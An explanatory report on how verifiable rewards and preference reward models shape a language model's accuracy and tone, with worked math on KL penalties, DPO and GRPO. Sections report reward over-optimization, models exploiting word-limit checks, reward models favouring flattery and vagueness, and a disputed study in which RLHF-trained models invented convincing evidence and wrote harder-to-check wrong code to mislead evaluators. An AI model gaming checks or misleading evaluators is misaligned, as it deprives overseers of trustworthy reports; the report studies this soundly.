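# Verifiable rewards and preference reward models: what each rewards, what each leaves out, and how each shapes a model's tone

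## Two ways to reward a language model's answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are methods of training a language model that can already produce fluent text. In both, the model writes answers to prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The methods differ in the scorer they use. RLHF uses a preference reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score any new answer. RLVR uses a verifier, a program (or a model with a reference answer) that checks whether an answer is correct.

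The choice of scorer affects a model's tone as well as its accuracy. An arithmetic verifier gives the same score to two correct answers even if one is curt and the other chatty, whereas a preference reward model combines length, warmth, confidence and correctness into a single score.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3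 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama 3.1 base models, answered the same prompt in two sentences that gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so it learns to reply rather than to write users' questions. SFT teaches the question-and-answer form, but it trains the model to reproduce particular wordings token by token, and its examples include no bad answers to avoid.

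Reinforcement learning trains a model on ratings of its own responses instead of giving it example answers to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Each rating covers the whole response. The model can develop habits that no human demonstrated, provided that responses with those habits score well.

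### The shared objective

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The reference model is the copy of the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Many developers hold the policy close to it with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from the reference model's, and a coefficient called beta (β) sets the weight of that cost. Training then seeks the policy π that does best on

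maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy, r the reward, π_ref the reference model, and E an average over prompts and sampled answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over the policy's own answers. Suppose that the policy now gives some answer with probability 0.5 where the reference model gave it with probability 0.05. The logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. With β at 0.01, the answer carries a charge of 0.023, which is little beside a reward of 1.

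That is a realistic setting. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses a KL coefficient of 0.01 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Some researchers leave out the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the reason to keep it is that a preference reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized too far against that proxy ends up producing answers that score well but are not good.

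In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) write RLHF and RLVR the same way except for one term, r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x. In RLHF, r(x, y) is the score that a preference reward model gives to the whole answer. In RLVR, it is 1 if the result extracted from the answer is equivalent to the reference answer for that prompt, and 0 otherwise. The same algorithms can optimize either reward, including PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO, which scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt.

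*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "reward model" for any scorer, including verifiers, so this report uses the longer name "preference reward model" to distinguish these models from verifiers.

### One prompt, three answers

A model asked "What is 37 × 29?" can give the correct answer, 1073, in different ways. It might reply with only the number. It might explain that 37 × 30 is 1110 and that subtracting 37 leaves 1073. Or it might hedge by saying, "I think it's 1073, but you may want to check."

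A verifier extracts a short result from the reply, often by looking for a box or a set phrase that the prompt told the model to use, and compares it with the reference answer. If all three replies put the number where the verifier looks for it, all three earn 1. A preference reward model takes in the prompt and the full reply and gives each reply a single score. The three scores will almost certainly differ. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that only the gaps between scores carry meaning, because under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of pairwise choice, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

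For any β above zero, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies that rule with β = 1 to an imaginary reference model that gives only these three replies. The preference scores are invented, and another preference reward model might well score the terse reply highest.

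| Reply | Verifier's reward | Preference score | Share in the reference model | Share after RLVR | Share after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 41% |
| At length | 1 | 2.0 | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Hedged | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Under the verifier, every probability grows by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so the policy keeps the reference model's mix of styles. Under the preference reward model, the worked explanation becomes more likely than the terse reply and the hedged reply nearly disappears, although the arithmetic is no better. Halving β to 0.5 raises the worked explanation's probability to 78% and leaves the RLVR column unchanged.

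The RLVR column stays the same only because this imaginary model never makes a mistake. If worked explanations reached 1073 more often than terse replies did, a larger fraction of them would earn the reward, and their share would rise. A correctness reward can therefore change how a model writes, but in the exact solution it does so only by favoring styles that are more often correct. Actual training runs use a finite number of samples and change parameters that all answers share, so they can have other side effects.

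Two of the three replies differ in how sure they sound. Hedging is giving an answer but marking it as uncertain, with words such as "I think" or "probably". Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Under a plain correctness reward, "I think it's 1073" earns 1, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a confident 1063.

Hedging is part of tone, which is how warm, formal, certain, flattering or playful an answer sounds. Lambert illustrates tone with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then offers much the same advice. Lambert distinguishes tone from format, which is the arrangement of an answer into headings, lists, line breaks and emojis. An ordinary verifier has no reference answer to compare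 these replies with, but a preference reward model can still score them.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate scorer but keeps the preferences. It rests on the exact solution above. If the best policy equals the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), one can turn the equation round and read the reward off the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Since pairwise preferences depend only on differences between scores, that extra quantity cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt meet. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy, the reference model and a pair of answers, of which people chose y_c and rejected y_r:

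−log σ( β · log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Minimizing the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

DPO can shape tone as RLHF does, because both train the model on people's preferences between answers, including preferences about tone. However, standard DPO learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers that the policy produces as it changes.

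### Where the methods came from

Researchers applied preference learning to video games before language models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between two segments of Atari play, trained a network to predict the choices, and trained a game-playing agent to maximize the predicted reward. Lambert credits a 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with formalizing many of the terms now used for text, including the learned reward model and the KL distance. Summarization and question-answering systems followed.

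The recipe that others copied came from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which applied it to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. According to Lambert, the developers used about 10,000 examples for SFT, pairwise comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the preference reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. DPO appeared in May 2023 and spread that autumn, after developers of open models found that it needed a lower learning rate.

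Researchers were rewarding language models for correct answers before the method was called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists several forerunners from 2022 onwards, such as STaR, which trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and VinePPO, which gave binary rewards on school and competition mathematics. The name RLVR came with Tülu 3 in late 2024, a project Lambert worked on. The team had first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but changed the name because many tasks can be checked even though they have no single correct answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same unit tests.

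In Tülu 3, the new method was a small final step. The developers trained the model on about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs (with DPO), then ran RLVR on some 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics. RLVR was central to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers first trained the model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off. The model learned to write a long reasoning trace, the text that comes before its final answer to the user.

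### Most developers use both

Later in R1's training, DeepSeek's developers fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, roughly a quarter of which were general queries not specific to reasoning. They then ran a last round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for everything else. Lambert notes that reasoning models still rely on large amounts of RLHF. Several 2026 recipes divide the training differently. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, for instance, were each distilled from specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4).

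Both kinds of reward can apply to a single answer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how the developers of a company's self-hosted model started with a verifier that checks whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions. They found that some answers passed the check but were still poor, so they added a penalty for any answer whose preference score fell below a threshold. For each prompt, they set the threshold at the average score of eight answers from a much larger model.

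OpenAI describes several reward signals for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The company does not publish the weights, and an outsider who notices that a released model flatters or hedges has no direct way to trace the habit to a particular signal.

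### The prompts change along with the reward

Even an otherwise well-controlled comparison between an RLVR model and an RLHF model can mislead, because the two tend to be trained on different kinds of prompts. RLVR requires prompts whose answers can be checked, so developers tend to use mathematics and code. RLHF needs no reference answers, and developers tend to use open-ended requests. Lambert's example is "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics", which calls for judgements of clarity and helpfulness. If the RLHF model turns out warmer, the preference reward model may have favoured warmth, or the model may have been trained on more conversations, which leave more room for warmth than mathematics and code do.

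Yin and colleagues call these two factors "where" a model trains and "what" earns the reward, and they designed their experiment to separate them. They drew 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, questions across many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat, and used the same optimizer throughout. Two runs used the same mathematics prompts in the same order, one with a verifier and one with a preference reward model, so any difference between them comes from the reward. Comparing runs that share a preference reward model but use different prompts isolates the effect of the prompts. The only missing combination is a verifier with the chat prompts, which was impossible because those prompts have no reference answers to check against.

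## What a preference reward model scores

A preference reward model learns only from raters' choices. For each pair of answers, the developer records the one a rater chose, y_c, and the one the rater rejected, y_r, but usually not the rater's reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which estimated where raters looked as they read, describes a rater who compared two replies to a question about flavorings for beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other claimed that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater marked the mayonnaise reply as more helpful. A reward model would receive that label but not the gaze data, which show the rater lingering on the odd claim.

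### From a choice to a number

A preference reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, r(x, y), instead of predicting the next token. That state depends on the prompt x and the whole answer y, so anything in either can affect the score.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how raters choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

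P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ is again the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's in proportion to the probability the network gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently therefore change it little.

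Some developers ask raters to rank several answers to a prompt, which yields more pairs for the same amount of reading. According to Lambert, the raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Because each answer appears in several pairs, the developers averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to keep the network from overfitting to prompts with many answers.

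### A ranking with no zero point

The training loss depends only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would leave the loss unchanged. A trained network still produces scores around some average for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine that average. An answer about taxes that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, and neither score shows whether the answer is good enough to send to a user.

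A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is true. Tolstoy died in 1910. Suppose one answer says 1911, another says 1928, and the rater picks 1911. The loss treats this pair exactly as it would if the preferred answer were correct. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the rater often chooses between two flawed answers, and the network learns how to rank them without learning what would make either one good.

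Unlike a preference reward model, an outcome reward model has an absolute scale. Its developers label each answer separately as correct or incorrect and train the network to predict the label, so an output of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the answer is correct. Lambert points out that training a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer does not produce this scale. The resulting model only ranks answers by correctness.

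### How a feature acquires a weight

Any feature that helps predict the raters' choices can lower the loss. Suppose two answers differ only in one feature, and raters pick the answer with that feature a fraction q of the time. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores satisfies σ(gap) = q, or gap = log[ q / (1 − q) ]. If raters pick the answer with the feature 62% of the time, the feature adds about 0.5 points to the score.

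A reward model can learn to reward a feature even if raters don't care about it. If raters like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to contain more technical terms, then technical terms will predict the raters' choices. A reward model that measures thoroughness poorly will base part of its score on those terms.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such features without deciding in advance what they were. They took seven preference datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers. For each remaining pair of answers, they computed the difference between the two text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists into a small set of recurring patterns, found up to 32 features per dataset, and a language model described each one in words. The researchers then used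 a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant. The table gives some of the results.

| Preference data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
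| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| PRISM (conversations on contested topics) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit (votes on replies) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |

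The sustainability result is an example of a weight that nobody intended. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability when it is relevant.

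These are correlations in the data, but one experiment shows that such patterns carry over into a reward model. Many LMArena voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the benchmark's other questions.

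A reward model can also give a feature more weight than raters do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models' choices differed most from the human majority's on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

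Raters also slightly favored jargon in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it. By the formula above, that preference alone would justify a weight of only 0.18 points. Part of the mismatch may come from the test, since rewriting makes a feature more conspicuous than it is in ordinary answers, and people may react against it.

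Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the weight the reward model gave to unwanted features by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to show the feature. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose slightly for list structure and flattery because the correction overshot.

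### What training does with the weight

A small weight in the reward model can become a strong habit in the policy. The reason lies in the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. To see why reweighting the reference model by exp(r/β) gives the best policy, write the objective for one prompt as a sum over possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Now write the reweighted policy as

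π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z, the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this round, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(y) = β · log[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. A constant added to every score for the prompt cancels in the rescaling, so the missing zero point does not affect the best policy either.

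Suppose a feature worth 0.5 points appears in 20% of the reference model's answers, and answers with and without it score equally well in every other respect. With β at 0.25, the odds of seeing the feature are multiplied by exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. They rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 1.85, so the feature appears in about 65% of answers. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the feature 62% of the time, so a mild preference more than triples how often it appears. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 148 and the feature appears in 97% of answers.

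Real training runs usually stop before they reach this solution, and few features are independent of everything else. If jargon made answers less clear and raters penalized that, the rise would be smaller.

### Reward over-optimization

The exponential also applies to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers has some odd property, and the reward model overrates such answers by 3 points. The best policy produces them about 2% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99% of the time with β at 0.25. Mistakes are also likely on rare answers, because the reward model was trained on few comparisons that involved them.

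In reward over-optimization, a model's reward score keeps rising while its answers stop getting better. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by using PPO to train a policy against a proxy reward model, with a stronger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. The proxy's score and the gold score diverged as training went on, according to the summary in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026).

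Later work tries to make scoring more cautious where the reward model is uncertain. Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If eight of ten models give a suspicious answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, the average is still high at 1.4, but the lowest score is −1. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, using the lowest score or the penalized average reduced over-optimization. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. If the uncertainty about a score follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula replaces the score with μ − σ²/(2β), so a lower β means a larger penalty for uncertainty.

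Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) pointed out that ensembles are limited because their members can share the same faults. Ten reward models that learned from the same raters may all overrate the same plausible mistake, leaving no disagreement to penalize. Gao and colleagues' design could not expose this problem because it treated the gold model's judgment as the truth.

### Strength of preference and disagreement between raters

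Many raters can say how much better one answer is, for instance on a five-point scale, but developers usually record only a winner and a loser. For Llama 2, Meta instead subtracted a margin m inside the loss, −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m ), so that a clear win required a larger score gap than a narrow one. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as they scaled up.

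Without a margin, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how often raters choose one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If sixty raters slightly prefer answer A for its wording and forty strongly prefer B because A contains dangerous advice, A gets the higher score. Hahami and colleagues make the related criticism that the standard loss treats a choice made with 0.51 confidence as the same label as one made with 0.99 confidence.

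A preference reward model also hides disagreement between raters. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to lists, while the majority prefer lists. A single reward model fitted to all the raters will tend to score lists higher, even for those 18%. Datasets conflict too. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, so if a developer mixes the three, the weight the reward model gives to such jokes depends on the proportions of the mixture.

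Such disagreement does not explain all of a reward model's errors. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they also gave the models four explicit measurements (length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84. The models could in principle have learned all four from the text, so at least some of the original shortfall was a failure to learn rather than noise in the labels.

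One way to handle disagreement is to tell the reward model whose preferences to apply. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six scorers, two of them trained reward models, descriptions of imaginary users with particular values and style preferences. With a full description, the best scorer chose the answer that suited the user just under 75% of the time. With only the relevant details, accuracy passed 99%, partly because the test kept only pairs that GPT-4.1 ranked perfectly with those details. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted the user's preferred style, the scorers tended to choose the one that fitted the style.

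### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater cannot penalize an error they miss. Training on that rater's choices might therefore not only fail to correct errors but also make them harder to notice, since responses with less noticeable errors can score higher.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models that are now several generations old. In the question-answering part, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The experimenters trained it with PPO against either a task-specific preference reward model, based on people's judgments of such arguments, or a general one, based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming part, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a weak verifier that imitated raters. Because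 a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, the verifier gave a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem and 0 otherwise.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators who judged answers to the questions had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

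| Reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong option. The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and people mistook their wrong answers for correct ones much less often.

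The result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They repeated one question-answering setting with the problems fixed and a newer model, Llama 3.1. The policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy, and its accuracy rose above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. They did not repeat the other two settings. In a forum version of the critique, they say they do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But their findings weaken the evidence that an ordinary RLHF run produces the effect at the size in the table.

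### Can the score encode correctness?

The argument about features applies to correctness too. If raters can tell right answers from wrong ones more often than not, correctness predicts their choices, and the reward model learns a weight for it. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions partly because correctness might be the main factor in raters' choices on those questions. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that training a policy on a reward based on human judgments can make it more accurate.

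Two studies looked for correctness inside reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found internal features that rise with human preference and that GPT-4o described in terms such as factual accuracy and technical competence. One of them responds to calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, but that doesn't show that it detects whether they are correct. *SparseRM* (2025) built a preference model from the internal features of Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper links four of the ten most prominent features to judging whether statements are correct. Only one of the four, which responds to untrue remarks, is closely related to correctness. The other three respond to concluding statements, disagreement and joking.

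Even when a preference reward model gives correctness substantial weight, stylistic features can together outweigh it. If raters pick the correct answer 82% of the time, correctness is worth about 1.5 points, the same as three stylistic features worth 0.5 each. A wrong answer with four such features would outscore a correct answer with none.

A reward model may be able to favor true answers even on questions its raters cannot check, because it starts as a language model that has already learned many facts. On questions raters can check, truth predicts their choices, so training may lead the model to give higher scores to answers its network represents as true. This could carry over to questions they cannot check. But what raters would believe predicts their choices at least as well, and better wherever they were wrong. Developers can push the network towards truth by adding pairs whose winner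 they know to be correct, but they need a way to check those answers that does not depend on raters' impressions.

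## What a correctness check scores

A verifier scores only the result it extracts from an answer, so most of the answer's wording doesn't affect the score. What counts as the result depends on the task.

### Mathematics, code and checkable instructions

Lambert's example prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and uses a LaTeX command to put 77 in a box. A regular expression (a text-search pattern) finds the box, and the verifier compares its contents with 77. A reply that boxed 77 after a joke, an apology or faulty addition would earn the same reward of 1.

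For code, the verifier runs the program. In Lambert's example, the tests check that a Python function for the nth Fibonacci number returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A program usually earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test, although some developers give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Comments and variable names don't affect the reward unless they break the program.

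Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds checks on constraints, such as a required format. If a prompt asks for at most 100 words, a few lines of code can count the words. A verifiable reward can therefore target style if someone can write the check, which is easy for word limits, headings or a banned phrase, and much harder for warmth.

A constraint check measures only whether a response meets the constraint. If the limit is 100 words, a one-word reply gets the same score as a good summary within the limit. Mroueh notes that the Tülu 3 team saw models exploit such checks when the KL penalty was weak.

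When correct answers vary too much for a program to match, developers can use a language model as the verifier and give it the reference answer to judge against. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that all these methods depend on a trusted reference or test and a reliable checker.

### From 1s and 0s to a training signal

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

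advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. For a success rate p, Mroueh gives these advantages as √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)). Rare successes on hard prompts therefore get large positive advantages, and rare failures on easy prompts get large negative ones. If seven of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

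If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no training signal, however much the answers differ in tone. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

A preference reward model seldom gives eight answers the same score. If all eight are correct but four score 2.0 and the other four score 2.1, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore continues to change the style of answers that are already correct.

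Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If both correct answers in a group happen to open with "Sure!", training makes that opening more likely along with the correct arithmetic. Over many prompts, these coincidences tend to average out, unless the opening is correlated with correct answers.

### Why the exact solution preserves style

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, as the previous section derived. A reward of 0 or 1 leaves only two possible factors, e^(1/β) for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. If the reference model is correct with probability q, then

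π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(1/β) / Z if y is correct

π*(y) = π_ref(y) / Z if y is wrong

where Z = q · e^(1/β) + 1 − q.

If a reference model is correct 30% of the time and β is 0.5, the factor for correct answers is e², or about 7.39. Correct answers then have a weight of 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 against 0.7 for wrong ones, so the trained policy is correct 76% of the time.

As in the 37 × 29 example, the shared factor cancels when we compare any two correct answers, a and b:

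π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)

If one in five of the reference model's correct answers to a prompt used a bulleted list, one in five of the trained policy's correct answers will too. The same is true of wrong answers.

One can also prove this by splitting up the KL divergence, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If z is the trained policy's success rate, then

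KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(z ‖ q) + z · KL(π⁺ ‖ π_ref⁺) + (1 − z) · KL(π⁻ ‖ π_ref⁻)

Here KL(z ‖ q) compares only the two success rates, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the policy's distributions over correct answers and over wrong answers. The average reward is z. Changing the style of correct answers increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy makes the second and third terms zero.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the factors but not this argument. Mroueh proves that the best policy at each iteration multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on whether the answer is correct and on the previous policy's success rate for that prompt. With the division, the same β keeps the policy less close to the reference model. In the example above, the exact solution after one GRPO iteration would be correct about 97%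 of the time instead of 76%.

### Why style moves anyway

The overall mix can still shift towards styles that are more often correct. Suppose half of the reference model's answers show worked steps and half are terse, and that 50% of the worked answers are correct but only 10% of the terse ones. With β at 0.5, the worked answers have a weight of 0.5 × (0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5) = 2.10, and the terse answers 0.5 × (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9) = 0.82. Worked answers rise from 50% to 72% of the total, even though the reward depends only on correctness. As β approaches zero, their share approaches 83%, which is their share of the reference model's correct answers.

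Training can eliminate the less favored styles almost entirely. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on mixtures of sources that wrote out solutions in different formats, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Within the first epoch, one model's answers converged on the format of TinyGSM, a set of school math problems with solutions in Python. Most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time, as one would expect if that format was the most reliable. A larger KL penalty preserved some answers in the other formats, and removing the penalty gave similar performance.

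Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the success rate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution of only correct answers is then optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single answer. The objective no longer determines the mix of styles, so the mix depends on the path training takes.

Training on a correctness check can favor whichever correct answer is already more common. Suppose a policy chooses among three replies: a terse correct one (20%), a detailed correct one (10%) and a wrong one (70%). Each reply has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The gradient of the average reward with respect to each number is the reply's probability times its reward minus the average, that is, probability × (reward − average reward). If correct replies earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average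 reward is 0.3, so the gradient is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the terse reply and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the detailed one. If we follow the gradient in small steps until 99% of replies are correct, the ratio of terse to detailed replies grows from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both earn the same reward.

A real network shares its parameters among all answers, so the numbers would differ. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective itself. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it.

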